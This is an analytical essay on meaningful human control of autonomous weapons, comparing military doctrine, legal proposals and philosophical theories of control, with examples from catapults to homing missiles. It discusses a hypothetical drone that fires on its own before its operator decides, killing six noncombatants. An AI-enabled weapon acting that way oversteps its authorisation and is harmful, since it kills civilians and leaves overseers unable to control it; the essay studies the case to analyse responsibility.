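Suppose a gun crew fires at a tank while a bulldozer is working 200 metres away. The shells have a circular error probable of 50 metres. If the misses again follow a bell curve, the chance that a shell lands more than *r* metres from the tank is 2 to the power of −(*r*/50)², so about one shell in 65,000 would land more than 200 metres away. Misread maps and wrong settings make large misses more common than this, but the risk to the bulldozer driver still falls sharply with distance from the tank.

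Suppose the gun is replaced with a weapon like one that Wood describes, which can tell tanks from cars but not reliably from bulldozers. If it searches an area ten kilometres across and mistakes one bulldozer in 20 for a tank, distance from the tank no longer protects the driver. His bulldozer is as likely to be mistaken for a tank at five kilometres as at 200 metres, and the risk is the same if there is no tank in the area. More accurate guidance puts him in more danger, because the weapon then hits the bulldozer squarely.

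The remedies differ too. The gun crew can watch where a shell falls and correct their aim. To prevent a weapon from choosing the wrong target, somebody has to improve its recognition, keep it away from building sites or look at the bulldozer before the weapon strikes.

A catapult's inaccuracy does not show that its crew lacked control, because the crew chose the point around which the shots fell. A gun crew that mistakes a bulldozer for a tank has used its control badly, but it still chose the target. The distinction between choosing a target and hitting it becomes less useful as the shots spread more widely. If shells scatter over a whole village, the crew has in effect chosen the village, whatever building it aimed at.

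### What counts as an individual attack

If control requires a person to choose the target, it matters how often that person has to choose. Article 36 asked for control over "individual attacks", and Human Rights Watch and IHRC contrast such attacks with "overall operations", but neither phrase limits how large an attack may be.

Wood considers the narrowest reading, in which each strike is a separate attack. A cluster bomb that scatters dozens of bomblets then carries out dozens of attacks, and a missile with several warheads carries out several. The user cannot foresee the exact conditions each bomblet or warhead will meet, so these weapons might fail the requirement even though they are not autonomous. Wood adds that in international law an "attack" can be a larger concerted effort.

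His objection works against the narrow wording but not against the underlying idea. Article 36 had accepted that one attack may include several target objects. A simple bomblet falls where wind and gravity take it and does not select a target. If planners set the coordinates for each warhead, people have chosen all the targets. Bomblets that use their own sensors to search for vehicles are a harder case.

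Defining "attack" very broadly makes the requirement too easy to meet. If a week of strikes on enemy armour across a province counts as one attack, a commander who signs one order counts as having controlled every strike, including those on targets the weapons found on their own.

The historical claim depends on this choice. On the narrow reading, people lost control as soon as they used weapons that hit many separate people or objects at once, while on the wide one they still have it, because somebody always orders the operation. The claim that they lost it when weapons began choosing targets requires a unit in between, such as a strike on a particular object or group that a person has identified at a known place and time. Human Rights Watch and IHRC draw a parallel with a 2007 judgment on genocide in Bosnia. The International Court of Justice held that a state is responsible for an armed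 group's crimes only if it had effective control over each operation in which they took place, not just over the group's actions in general. The parallel supports looking at specific events, but a military operation can be far larger than a strike.

The narrow reading is also the one Wood calls a "ban in disguise", because no weapon that operates without supervision could meet it. He objects that it would also forbid automatic missile defences that he considers acceptable.

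Human Rights Watch openly seeks a ban. The 2016 memorandum says that only a prohibition can guarantee control over individual attacks, and Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026) renewed the call for a treaty. Amoroso and Tamburrini write that the arguments for meaningful human control "largely coincide" with those for a ban. Wood acknowledges that campaigners openly call for a ban, but he objects that they also promote an appealing principle without saying that it leads to the same result.

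Being open about the aim does not answer his point about missile defences. Asaro would answer it by letting a treaty exempt borderline cases, such as anti-missile systems, supervised weapons and reactive armour, which explodes outwards to protect a vehicle from an incoming round. The ban would then apply mainly to weapons that choose whom to kill without supervision.

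## The case that control lies in planning and command

If control means choosing the target, people some distance from the gun have controlled most long-range fire. Many military writers and lawyers apply this point to the whole debate. An article in War on the Rocks objects that talk of a "loop" implies constant human oversight of each engagement, which even conventional weapons lack. On this view, control depends on the judgement of whoever authorised the force before the weapon was deployed.

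Merel Ekelhof, who studied targeting through interviews and conversations with more than 50 practitioners, develops this argument in detail. In *Autonomous weapons* (2018), an article on the ICRC's blog, she observes that the call to "maintain" human control assumes that people already have it, in past and present operations. She checks this assumption against a hypothetical routine mission in which a manned F-16 drops satellite-guided bombs on a military compound on a night of thick cloud and heavy rain.

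### A planned air strike, step by step

American doctrine divides targeting into six steps, which the US Army lawyer Jason DiNapoli sets out in *The End of the Loop* (2026). Ekelhof's mission fits them roughly as follows:

1. Objectives. A commander decides what the operation should achieve. The pilot has no part in this.
2. Target development. Staff identify the compound, collect what they can about it and check that it is a lawful military target. They generally don't yet consider which weapon to use.
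3. Choice of weapon and estimate of harm. Planners settle the type and number of bombs and the aim points, and estimate the harm to civilians. Here they expect the risk to be low if the crew follows the prescribed precautions.
4. Approval. The commander approves the target before take-off, with advice from lawyers and intelligence staff. The greater the concern about civilians, the more senior the person who must authorise the strike. When the risk is low, headquarters often lets the pilot attack without asking again.
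5. Execution. The pilot flies to where the bombs can reach the compound and releases them.
6. Assessment. The pilot reports what happened, but in such weather may have seen very little. Others may have to gather more information to find out what the bombs did.

Before take-off, the pilot receives a description of the compound, its coordinates, the estimate of civilian harm, the recommended weapons, the aim points and the weather forecast. In the air, the pilot would normally use sensors to confirm the target, but in this case will probably never see the compound or anything near it. The aircraft's computer suggests when to release the bombs, the pilot presses a switch, and the bombs steer themselves to the coordinates. The pilot never gathers intelligence about the target or assesses whether the attack is lawful. A pilot sent to wait for targets that have not yet appeared may be given only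 an area and a time, and may then attack without learning what kind of target it is.

Ekelhof sees arguments for and against calling the pilot's press of the switch meaningful control. The pilot expects a known weapon to have a known effect on a known target, which sounds like an informed decision. But the pilot also acts on a computer's cue and trusts that the attack is lawful. Ekelhof thinks it is more useful to ask whether the armed force as a whole controls its important targeting decisions. She calls this kind of control "distributed control". *Moving Beyond Semantics on Autonomous Weapons* (2019) concludes that meaningful human control is neither the only nor the best way to describe the human role.

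Ekelhof chose conditions that leave the pilot little to do. With a laser-guided bomb on a clear day, the pilot would have to find the target and might notice that something was wrong. But her example shows that having a pilot in the cockpit doesn't guarantee that the person releasing the weapon is informed.

The mission also divides the five parts of control among several people. The staff who know the compound best may not know which bomb will hit it. The planners can predict the blast but depend on someone else's information about the area. The pilot can still call off the attack at the last moment, but is unlikely to see a reason to. If someone last checked the compound two hours before impact, a civilian could since have walked there from ten kilometres away. Unless somebody else is watching, no one in the chain meets ICRAC's condition about awareness. Distributing control among many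 people therefore fails the strict standard and substitutes one that an organisation can meet.

### Control before, during and after the fighting

Roff and Moyes also look beyond the operator, describing three layers of control that apply before, during and after a war. The people who design and buy a weapon should issue guidance on where soldiers can use it safely. During the war, a commander combines that guidance with knowledge of a particular place and time, and weighs the expected result against the risk of unwanted ones. This is harder when the weapon is less predictable, the setting more complex, the area wider or the mission longer. Each layer affects the others. For example, a commander can't reliably predict what a weapon will do if nobody tested it properly.

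But Roff and Moyes do not accept control at one layer as a substitute for control at another. They infer from the precautions in Article 57 that a person must make a legal judgement about each attack. In their view, a weapon may not move from one attack to the next unless a person orders it to. They fear that if "attack" is defined more and more broadly, the commander will know less about any particular place within it.

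Taken literally, Roff and Moyes's insistence on the tactical level would rule out Ekelhof's strike, because most of the judgement in it happens at a higher headquarters. That seems too strict. The headquarters examines one compound and approves one attack on it, which is the kind of case-by-case judgement Roff and Moyes want. The rank of the person who makes the judgement matters less than whether the judgement concerns a single attack or a whole campaign.

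Their third layer, accountability, is open to a different objection. Lena Trabucco, a specialist in AI and international law, argues in an article for the Modern War Institute that accountability comes after an attack and doesn't affect how the weapon behaves, so it is not part of control. Roff and Moyes reply in effect that people who expect to face consequences act differently beforehand. This is plausible for the commander who decides whether to use a weapon, but it doesn't help once the weapon is in flight.

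Jonathan Kwik's *A Practicable Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control* connects the elements of control in a sequence. Awareness of the weapon and the situation guides the choice of weapon and the limits on where and when it operates. Awareness and those limits together let someone predict the result, and accountability depends on the earlier elements. An error in one element therefore affects those that depend on it. Kwik lists three ways awareness fails: the user does not understand the system, trusts it too much, or knows too little about the surroundings. A planner can choose the right bomb for a building and still badly mispredict the result because the report on who was inside was wrong.

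### "Appropriate levels of human judgment"

U.S. policy on autonomy in weapons requires designs that let commanders and operators apply "appropriate levels of human judgment" when they use force. Ashton Carter, then deputy secretary of defense, issued this requirement in Directive 3000.09 in November 2012, and the U.S. Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) kept it when it replaced that version. Depending on the weapon, the requirement may mean approving every shot or deciding when to switch the weapon on. The department also requires realistic testing and expects everyone who authorises, directs or operates these weapons to take appropriate care and follow the law of war.

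The difficulty is that "appropriate" is vague. Human Rights Watch (2023) complained that the revision kept the old wording and missed a chance to clarify it. "Meaningful" is hardly more precise, but it implies that some kinds of human involvement are not enough. The American phrase lets the department decide what is enough, and the directive does not prohibit any type of autonomous weapon outright.

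American allies use different wording. According to The Cove, an Australian Army publication, Britain refers to both "appropriate human oversight" and meaningful human control through "context-appropriate human involvement". NATO calls for appropriate judgement and care, with clear human responsibility.

CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* reports that a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 gave the secretary of defense 90 days to update the directive and ordered annual reviews after that. In July, Tan (2026) wrote in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* that people still could not agree on what "autonomous weapons" meant. The deadline was 3 September, but no new version seems to have appeared by early December, which leaves the 2023 text in force.

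Congress may go further. In June the Senate Armed Services Committee finished a draft defence bill that would write the phrase about human judgement into law, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). Under the draft, such judgement should involve human supervision, a way to intervene or end the operation, monitoring data for the controllers, and records of how the system selected its targets. The provision for intervening is close to ICRAC's third condition, which American negotiators have resisted in Geneva.

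### Two proposals from army lawyers

In *Command Responsibility* (2021), Miller, a US Army lawyer, tries to give the disputed phrase "meaningful human control" a meaning that soldiers already know. He defines it as the control a commander needs to command responsibly. Commanders train their troops, set their rules of engagement and restrict where they may fire, but they do not pull every trigger. Miller says commanders must understand what an autonomous weapon can and can't do, and pass this on to their forces. They must also be able to limit at least the time and area in which it operates, and to find out why it did something unexpected.

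Miller's example is a weapon that hunts tanks and mistakes civilian vehicles for them slightly more often than a person would. The commander could confine it to stretches of road far from towns, use it when there is little traffic, and put up roadblocks to keep civilians out. Closer to a town, she could program it not to fire on hospitals or crowded districts. If it cannot tell tanks from civilian vehicles in the streets, she would need a person to approve or supervise the attacks, or could send crewed helicopters instead. She would also have to decide in advance what the weapon should do if jamming cut it off from its supervisor.

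Under this version of control, a commander who cannot keep a weapon within a given area and period does not meaningfully control it, whatever her rank. But Miller's account of accountability is weaker. He accepts that nobody may be liable the first time a properly tested weapon does something unforeseeable, and compares this with a guided bomb that goes astray because of an unexpected fault. The commander must then investigate and prevent a repetition, and cannot use the same excuse if it happens again.

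It could work more often than Miller suggests. A weapon might attack a dozen wrong targets before anyone starts an investigation, and a system that learns from data can fail in a new way each time. There is also a legal gap, because command responsibility for negligence requires a crime, as Roff and Moyes note. A machine can't intend a crime, so there may be no crime by a subordinate for the commander to answer for. She could still be liable for her own decision to use the weapon, but under ordinary rules of responsibility rather than the special rule for commanders.

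DiNapoli wants the Department of Defense to drop terms like "human in the loop" and openly adopt meaningful human control. He would apply it to all of targeting, because Directive 3000.09 leaves a large gap. In a 2020 exercise, the US Army tested one system that compiled data for targeting, another that recognised threats and generated coordinates, and a third that matched targets with weapons. None of the three was itself a weapon, so the directive did not cover them.

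DiNapoli defines human control of a system as generally meaningful "if a human maintains the ability to understand and shape its outcomes". People can exercise this control as designers and testers, as operators, or as supervisors, and less involvement in one role requires more in another. He rejects the ability to intervene as a general requirement because many states already use defences that leave no time to intervene. He also argues that the United States applies such a standard in practice. American diplomats say that machines should "help effectuate the intention of commanders", and DiNapoli asks how a state could ensure that without control.

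Control through planning and command still requires a weapon's designers to understand how it works. A mortar crew does not need to know Newton's laws, but the department would hesitate to issue a mortar whose designers did not understand how it worked. DiNapoli applies the same test to an analyst who asks an AI platform for ten priority targets. However carefully she words the request, her control is an illusion if even the developers do not understand how the platform produces its answers.

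DiNapoli's reason for wanting people involved is hard to reconcile with his willingness to place control in the design phase. He describes a drone that follows enemy fighters through a city and lawfully fires when few civilians are near, though one block further on there would have been none. A person might have waited, but only someone following events at the time could make that choice, not a programmer who finished work years earlier.

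### What a siege commander could control

If control can belong to a command, it may have existed in past wars even where the individuals operating the weapons lacked it. In a siege, for example, a commander might decide to breach a particular stretch of wall. Scouts and deserters tell him what stands behind it. His engineer has fired trial stones and knows roughly where the next will land. The commander can order the engine to stop between shots, and he answers to the king for the conduct of the siege. Together these people have a good deal of all five parts of control, while the men hauling on the ropes may have almost none.

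The engineer can pass DiNapoli's test without a theory of mechanics. DiNapoli accepts that people can understand a system through observation and testing alone, as Kepler understood the motion of the planets more than 50 years before Newton explained it.

An artillery staff can do the same on a larger scale. Observers report what they see, intelligence officers mark positions on a map, and a commander decides which to shell and when. The gunners receive only a bearing, an elevation and the number of rounds. A staff with good reports could know far more about the target than any gun crew. So even if the people who released projectiles lacked awareness, as Horowitz and Scharre say, someone else on their side may have had enough to control the attack.

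That conclusion depends on what the staff knew, because organisation can only bring together information that someone already has. If no one has looked behind the wall since the previous week, even a larger headquarters staff will not know that a family moved in yesterday.

### Responsibility among many hands

Dividing an attack among specialists can make it safer, because lawyers and analysts notice things a pilot would miss. It can also produce bad results for which nobody seems to be at fault. Suppose five people each handle one part of a strike and each gets it right 98 times in 100. If their mistakes are independent and no one catches them, about one strike in ten will contain an error, even though each person is almost always right.

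Trabucco imagines a case of this kind in her article for the Modern War Institute. An AI-enabled drone detects enemy forces in a vehicle in a remote area and predicts that they will enter a residential district in fifteen seconds. It sends the operator a request to strike, but the operator is still deliberating when the drone fires with one second left, and six noncombatants die. The developers had set the limits of the drone's behaviour, and a planner had authorised it to strike in remote areas. The developers, the planner and the operator all influenced the result, but none of them decided to make this attack. Trabucco argues that control can enter at each stage, but she does not claim that the stages add up to meaningful control.

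DiNapoli is more confident that meaningful control ensures accountability. If a drone told to attack a man in a blue hat kills a civilian, he would look for the person who made the error. The commander may have described the target badly, the designers may have built a system that confuses blue with yellow, or the trainers may have failed to mention that it can't tell colours apart. This is a sensible way to investigate, but a naval accident that DiNapoli discusses suggests that people higher up the chain are not reliably blamed.

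In August 2017 the destroyer USS *John S. McCain* collided with a tanker near Singapore, and ten sailors died. The Navy blamed the crew and charged the captain with homicide and a chief petty officer with dereliction of duty. Civilian investigators found that the design of the ship's new touch-screen steering system had made the crew's errors more likely. The people who developed and introduced that system faced no known consequences. Although this was an accident and not an attack, it shows how a crew can be blamed for the results of decisions that other people made long before.

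Another weakness is that almost any army could claim to meet the planning view's standard, since every army has commanders, orders and somebody who approved the weapons. DiNapoli quotes an argument that even when an automatic gun fires without an operator's approval, its programmers have "truly" made the targeting decision. By that reasoning, every programmed weapon is under human control because somebody wrote the program. DiNapoli reports that the ICRC doubts that control during development and deployment can make up for little or no control when the weapon selects and attacks its targets.

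The planning view is useful as a test only if some attacks can fail it. One way to ensure this is to require that an identifiable person judged the particular attack, with a reasonably recent picture of the place and a fair idea of what the weapon would do there. The siege commander can pass, and so can the officer who approved the strike on the compound if he also saw the plan for the bombs. A general who orders his guns to shell whatever lies beyond the river fails, however good his staff. Miller's tank-hunting weapon is harder to judge because the commander chose the stretch of road, the hours and the type of target, and may know the road well, but no person chose the vehicle that the weapon destroys. For Miller that can be enough control, while for Roff and Moyes it depends on whether everything the weapon does on that road still counts as one attack.

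## Philosophers' tests of control, applied to a trebuchet, a mine and a homing missile

Whether Miller's commander controls what her tank-hunting weapon does on the road depends on how much of an outcome a person must control to be responsible for it. Philosophers worked on that question long before anyone proposed autonomous weapons.

### Guidance control

An influential answer comes from the debate on free will. In the chapter *Responsibility for Consequences*, Fischer and Ravizza (1998) argue that people can be responsible for an action even if they could not have done anything else. They need only "guidance control", which means that the action comes from a mechanism that is their own and moderately responsive to reasons.

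The mechanism is whatever process leads a person to act, such as ordinary deliberation. It responds to reasons if, in a wide enough range of situations, the person would recognise a strong reason to do something else and act on it. Powerful drugs, phobias and some brain injuries prevent this. An agoraphobic may see someone in danger in the street, accept that he ought to help and still be unable to go outside. The mechanism is a person's own if she has taken responsibility for it, which someone acting under brainwashing has not done. Someone who settles an important matter by tossing a coin has taken responsibility, because she knows she chose a random method and is answerable for the result.

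Fischer's *Responsibility, Control, and Omissions* (1997) distinguishes guidance control from "regulative control", the power to do something else. A driver who steers a working car to the right has both, because he could have steered left. If the steering had a hidden fault that would have taken the car to the right whatever he did, and he turned right as he meant to, he would still have guided the car, but he would not have had regulative control.

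ICRAC's interruption condition requires regulative control over an attack already under way. An archer lacks this once the arrow is in the air, but he still has guidance control of the shot if he looked, thought and would have lowered the bow for a good reason. On this theory, being unable to recall a projectile does not by itself reduce anyone's responsibility for releasing it.

Guidance control of a weapon's release must have been common in war, since it requires little more than a sane soldier whom nobody has forced or deceived. Control of the consequences is harder to establish. Fischer and Ravizza discuss the *Exxon Valdez*, the tanker that spilled oil off Alaska in 1989. The captain was presumably responsible for how he steered, but people mainly want to know whether he was responsible for the oil slick. Likewise, a soldier who buries a mine clearly controls his own hands, but the main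 question is whether he controls the mine's effects.

### Tracking and tracing

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, extend guidance control to people who act through machines. They treat an autonomous weapon as part of the mechanism by which a commander acts. They require the whole mechanism to respond to reasons ("tracking") and somebody to own it ("tracing"). *Autonomous Cyber Weapons as AI-Enabled Digital Harms* (2026) calls this the "standard account" of meaningful human control.

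Tracking comes from Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge. A belief tracks a fact only if it would change when the fact changed. For example, a television viewer might see Federer win the Wimbledon final, unaware that rain has stopped play and the BBC is showing last year's match. If Federer then wins this year's final too, the viewer's belief that he won this year is true. But the viewer would have believed it even if Federer had lost, so Nozick would not call it knowledge.

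Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven apply this idea twice. The system must track the facts, registering children at the target if and only if they are there. It must also track the relevant moral reasons of the people behind it, so that it would behave differently if those reasons changed. *Crisis Governance at the Joints* (2026) calls these requirements world-tracking and reason-tracking, and includes changes in instructions among the things a system must respond to.

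Good results do not prove that a system tracks the right thing. One image classifier seemed to separate wolves from huskies without error, but it had learned to look for snow, because most of the wolves in its training pictures stood in snow. It would have labelled a husky in the snow a wolf. Tracking also depends on what the users know. A fuel gauge that always reads ten per cent too high tracks the fuel only for a crew that knows about the error. The same would be true of a catapult that always throws long.

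Tracing works backwards from the outcome. A drunk driver may be unable to control the car when he hits someone, but his responsibility traces back to his decision to drink before driving. Similarly, a weapon's behaviour must trace back to at least one person involved in designing, programming, deploying or operating it. That person must be in a position to understand what the weapon can do, what effects it may have, and that others may fairly hold her to account for them.

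A group can fail the tracing condition even if its members have all the necessary understanding between them. The programmers may know a weapon's limits but regard its use as the commander's responsibility, while the commander accepts responsibility but overestimates the weapon. No one person then understands both the weapon's limits and their own responsibility for its use. The distributed control that Ekelhof describes can therefore fail the condition even when the staff work is thorough.

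Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven concluded in 2018 that the robots of the time would not be under meaningful human control if they could start attacks unsupervised in unstructured environments. They left open whether better technology, training and institutions could change this.

Their account has the odd result that control would be easier for people with fewer scruples. If a commander knows that a weapon cannot comply with the law of war and uses it for an unlawful attack, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven say that the weapon passes both tests, because it responds to the reasons the commander actually has. The same weapon would fail the tracking test in the hands of a conscientious commander, because she has reasons that it does not respond to. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) relays an argument that avoids this result by requiring the system to respond to the reasons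 that ought to count, whether or not they move the user. The weapon then fails in both commanders' hands. A swordsman who kills prisoners would still pass, provided he could recognise the reason to spare them and ignored it.

### The thermostat and the shot into the air

Wood accepts guidance control as a starting point but argues, in an article published online in November 2025, that tracking demands too much. He imagines that he has set his office thermostat to 72 degrees Fahrenheit (22 °C) and that a colleague whose medical condition makes a cold room dangerous is coming to a meeting. The colleague's condition is a moral reason to raise the temperature, but the thermostat cannot respond to it.

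Wood then supposes that the thermostat uses machine learning to keep the room at what feels like 72 degrees to him, and that he can change the setting only early in the morning. On the day of the visit he wears a thick sweater, so the thermostat cools the room. This is bad for the colleague, but Wood thinks the thermostat was under his control throughout and that he is at fault for forgetting about his guest.

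Wood also imagines someone firing a gun blindly into the air. The shooter does not control where the bullets land, but Wood says the shooter clearly controls the gun and is using that control negligently and criminally. Anyone who denies this, he argues, must also accept that wind can take control away. He adds that international law nowhere requires weapons to respond to reasons, because nobody expects weapons to make decisions.

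The thermostat is the weaker example because, according to Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, the relevant reasons depend on the setting. They say a hospital robot should respond more to a person's distress than a shop robot should. Similarly, an office thermostat need not detect illness, though one in an intensive care ward perhaps should.

The shot into the air shows that someone can control a weapon without controlling the attack. The shooter decides when the gun fires but not what the bullet hits, which people usually care about more in war. The case also fits poorly with Wood's own theory. He later says that users have meaningful control if they know the weapon well enough to "reasonably foresee" the outcomes, and this shooter cannot foresee them.

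Wind reduces a marksman's control by degrees. He keeps most of it in a breeze he can judge but loses much of it when he shoots in a gale at a target beside a school. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven can accept this, because they require a system to respond to the facts only up to a reasonable threshold.

### Weapons that extend the user's will

Wood replaces tracking with the question of whether a weapon extends its user's will. He borrows a distinction from Sean Welsh between the "policy loop", in which people set the rules a weapon follows, and the "firing loop", in which the weapon carries them out. Wood thinks people need to be only in the policy loop. Davidovic (2022) describes a working example in *What's Wrong with Wanting a "Human in the Loop"?* Aegis, a ship's weapon system that can track and engage over 100 targets at once, has four levels of autonomy, and the commander chooses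 in advance which level applies to each kind of threat.

Users can limit a weapon physically, by place and time, or by type of target. A drone with a range of five miles cannot attack a city fifty miles away. A user might launch an anti-tank weapon only at night, when enemy tanks are still in the field but farmers are very unlikely to be out on their machines. The user might also require radar, sound and ground vibration all to match a tank before the weapon attacks, though it may make sense to switch off the vibration sensor on soft ground, where tanks shake the ground less. Wood excludes weapons that keep learning in the field, because his argument assumes that people have the final say over the program.

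Suppose a soldier wants to destroy every armoured vehicle in grid square D-14 and sends a weapon that can do it. Wood attributes each strike on those vehicles to the soldier's will. If the weapon hits a bulldozer instead, and the soldier knew this could happen, Wood still considers the weapon under meaningful control, like the grenade thrown into a building.

Wood contrasts these weapons with systems to which people hand over the decision itself, mainly software that recommends targets. Users see the software's answer before forming their own and may come to trust it more than themselves. On this view, a weapon that nobody supervises can be under better control than a software-generated list of targets that an officer signs.

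Wood anticipates the objection that officers also set parameters for such software. He answers that someone launching an autonomous weapon has to think through the whole attack beforehand, because they can't change it later. A careful commander would do this, but a hurried one could accept the manufacturer's default settings and hand over just as much of the decision.

Davidovic defends a similar view of target selection. She compares an operator who attacks one person in enemy uniform carrying a rocket launcher towards a friendly base with an operator who sets a defence system to attack anyone who fits that description. If the information is equally good, she sees no significant moral difference. But it may seldom be equally good, because someone looking at a particular man can notice a detail the description left out, such as that he is holding the launcher over his head to surrender it.

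### Three weapons

**The trebuchet.** An engineer wants to breach a wall 200 metres away. He has thrown trial stones and knows how widely they scatter. He would hold back the next stone if a truce began or children appeared on the wall, so he has guidance control.

The stone responds to nothing, but the engineer and his engine together track the wall well because they can respond to new facts and new orders between shots. They cannot do so during the few seconds of flight, but few people would set the threshold high enough to count that as failure. A more serious problem is that they cannot take account of a family living out of sight behind the wall, and only better scouting could fix that. The trebuchet passes the tracing test because the engineer understands his engine and knows whom the townspeople will blame. Wood's theory also counts this as control, because the stone can strike only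 near the aim point and only within seconds.

**The mine.** Soldiers bury anti-tank mines in a road where they expect an armoured attack. The local people have fled. Three months later the front has moved, and refugees drive a loaded lorry down the road.

The soldiers had guidance control when they laid the mines. The fuse responds to weight, much as the image classifier responded to snow, but on that day the mines seemed to track tanks because nothing else heavy was likely to come. The mine behaves the same way when the refugees set out, although the relevant facts have changed, and it would have behaved the same way during a ceasefire. Tracing can still succeed if an officer knew that the mines would outlast the battle and that civilians might return. His responsibility then goes back to the day the mines were laid, as the drunk driver's goes back to his first drink.

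Wood's verdict is less clear. If users who knowingly run a risk remain in control, the officer controlled the mine and was negligent. But Wood also says responsible use requires narrow limits on both place and time. A mine without a timer has a fixed place and a crude limit on target type, but it may stay live for years. One that switched itself off after 48 hours would meet his conditions much better and would have spared the refugees. It would also improve tracking, although its fuse would be just as crude.

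A homing missile searches a square two kilometres across and attacks the first object that looks like a tank to its sensors. The square contains four tanks and sometimes a combine harvester, which looks the same as a tank to the sensors. When the harvester is out, the missile is equally likely to meet any of the five machines first.

Say the harvester is out on nine days in ten but on only one night in fifty. By day, the missile's chance of hitting it is 0.9 × 1/5, or 18 per cent. At night, the chance is 0.02 × 1/5, or 0.4 per cent. If the tanks have left, the risk rises to 90 per cent by day and 2 per cent at night.

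For Wood, the night launch is a controlled attack with a small, known risk. A commander who knows about the harvester and launches by day is reckless but still has control. The tracking test gives a different result if it is applied to the missile alone, because the missile would attack a harvester at any hour, and launching at night only makes it unlikely to meet one.

However, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that people can achieve tracking by changing the surroundings. A self-driving car that cannot deal safely with cyclists may be under meaningful control if it has its own lane. Similarly, the missile may be under meaningful control if it is launched at night, as long as the farmer stays at home. The theories therefore largely agree about the night launch but disagree about the day launch.

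| | Trebuchet | Mine, three months later | Missile by day | Missile at night |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guidance control of the release | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Tracking by the weapon alone | No | No | No | No |
| Tracking by weapon, people and surroundings together | Yes, except during flight | No | No | Mostly |
| Tracing | Yes | If an officer foresaw that civilians might return | If the commander knew about the harvester problem | If the commander knew about the harvester problem |
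| Extension of the user's will | Yes | Doubtful without a timer | Yes, but reckless | Yes |

Tracing is easier to satisfy if it only requires that someone decided to use the weapon. In a reply to Isaac Taylor's work on collective responsibility, Wood (2024) argued that such a person is obvious in almost every case. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven also require that person to understand the weapon. If only the manufacturer knows that the missile confuses harvesters with tanks, and the commander launches it in good faith, they would find a responsibility gap, while Wood would hold the commander responsible.

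### Whether the weapon must respond, or the weapon and its crew

None of the three weapons tracks moral reasons by itself, and neither does a sword or a sling. If the tracking condition applied to the weapon alone, it would have the same problem as ICRAC's list.

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven can be read in two ways. When they define tracking, they include the human operators and their equipment in the system and do not require a machine to have any general capacity for moral understanding. But when they assess autonomous weapons, they ask whether the robots themselves can tell civilians from fighters and follow the reasoning that the law requires. Wood's objection is fair against that assessment but much weaker against the definition.

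The two passages are compatible if the demands on a weapon grow with the work it takes over. A trebuchet replaced human muscle, but its crew still looked and decided, and could respond to reasons until they released the stone. A missile that picks out its own target takes over some of the looking and deciding. It then makes sense to require that the missile respond to reasons as a person would have at that point, or that its users arrange things so it doesn't need to. On this reading, tracking requires of weapon and crew together only what an archer with a bow could do.

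The system must not be defined too broadly, though. If it includes the whole army, even the old mine counts as responding to a ceasefire, because a clearance team may dig it up next year. That would be too late for the refugees in the lorry. A reasonable limit is to count only people who could respond in time to affect the strike.

Wood and his opponents also differ over how many situations a weapon has to handle. Wood wants the weapon's rules to match the user's intentions in the place and period they have chosen. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven want the rules to match those intentions in a wide variety of situations, including unexpected ones. These are common in war, which favours the wider test for weapons that stay active for long. Wood's narrower test may be enough for a missile that flies for ten minutes over a desert.

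Wood's phrase "extending the will" also doesn't specify which of the user's aims matters. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* distinguishes near aims from distant ones and holds that a system can track the near ones perfectly while failing the distant ones. A missile might destroy everything tank-like in the square, as ordered, but in doing so wreck the harvest and defeat the commander's purpose of protecting the people who live there.

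No reply to Wood seems to have been published by early December 2026, but the recent paper *Autonomous Cyber Weapons as AI-Enabled Digital Harms* is relevant to the dispute. It turns control into a set of measures and gives the most weight to a person's ability to override the system. A trebuchet scores badly on that measure once the stone is in the air, as does any missile without a radio link.

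Others move towards Wood's position. Devitt's *Meaningful Human Command* (2023) had already considered whether people could authorise a system's later actions through a kind of contract made in advance. A different work with the same main title, *Meaningful Human Command* (2026), defines control as direct oversight with the power to intervene. It says that fielding autonomous systems and then holding them back to meet that requirement seems paradoxical, and proposes speaking of command instead. Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Saying "AI"*, add that people can rarely judge whether using a system is permissible from the system alone, because the context and the limits on its use usually matter more.

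Wood and the philosopher Battaglia agree that an "autonomous" machine does not have the autonomy of a moral agent, but they draw opposite conclusions. Battaglia thinks this supports the argument that giving machines authority over life and death is wrong, however advanced they become. Wood would answer that the missile has no authority, because it only carries out its user's rules. Battaglia's objection would apply equally to a missile that hit only tanks and never mistook a harvester for one.

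## Did users know what their weapons would hit? Siege engines, artillery and bombing

An archer has to see a child before he can choose not to shoot. ICRAC's awareness condition rests on that point, and Horowitz and Scharre reply that users of projectiles have hardly ever met the condition. A catapult crew outside a town wall, a gun crew behind a hill and a bomber crew above cloud all lacked full awareness of the target area, but to different degrees and for different reasons.

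### Bolts and stones

The first catapults were aimed weapons. Craftsmen at Syracuse built them around 400 BC as oversized mechanical bows, and the military history writer Markowitz compares them to sniper rifles. In *Ancient Artillery*, Maguire (2024) divides the later Roman machines into arrow-firers, whose gunners aimed directly at targets they could see, and stone-throwers, which usually lobbed their shot in a high arc.

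Julius Caesar described the use of a bolt-shooting catapult during his siege of Avaricum, in Gaul, in 52 BC. A defender stood in front of the gate throwing lumps of tallow into the fire burning the Roman siege works, until a bolt killed him. The next man stepped over the body, carried on and died the same way, and a third and then a fourth took his place. The crew could see each man, what he was doing and where the last bolt had gone, so they knew almost as much about their target as a swordsman would have.

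Users of accurate weapons did not always know whom they would hit. At a hill fort in southern England that the Romans attacked after invading in 43 CE, archaeologists found eleven bolt heads in a circle ten metres across, all inside the outline of one hut. Maguire puts the range at 150 to 170 metres and suggests that British chiefs may have met there. The crew could evidently hit the hut repeatedly, but its walls would have hidden whoever was inside.

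Scatter is not always a sign of poor control either. According to Markowitz, an ancient writer criticised a Greek repeating catapult for placing its bolts too close together. Its users wanted the shots to spread when they were shooting at a group of men.

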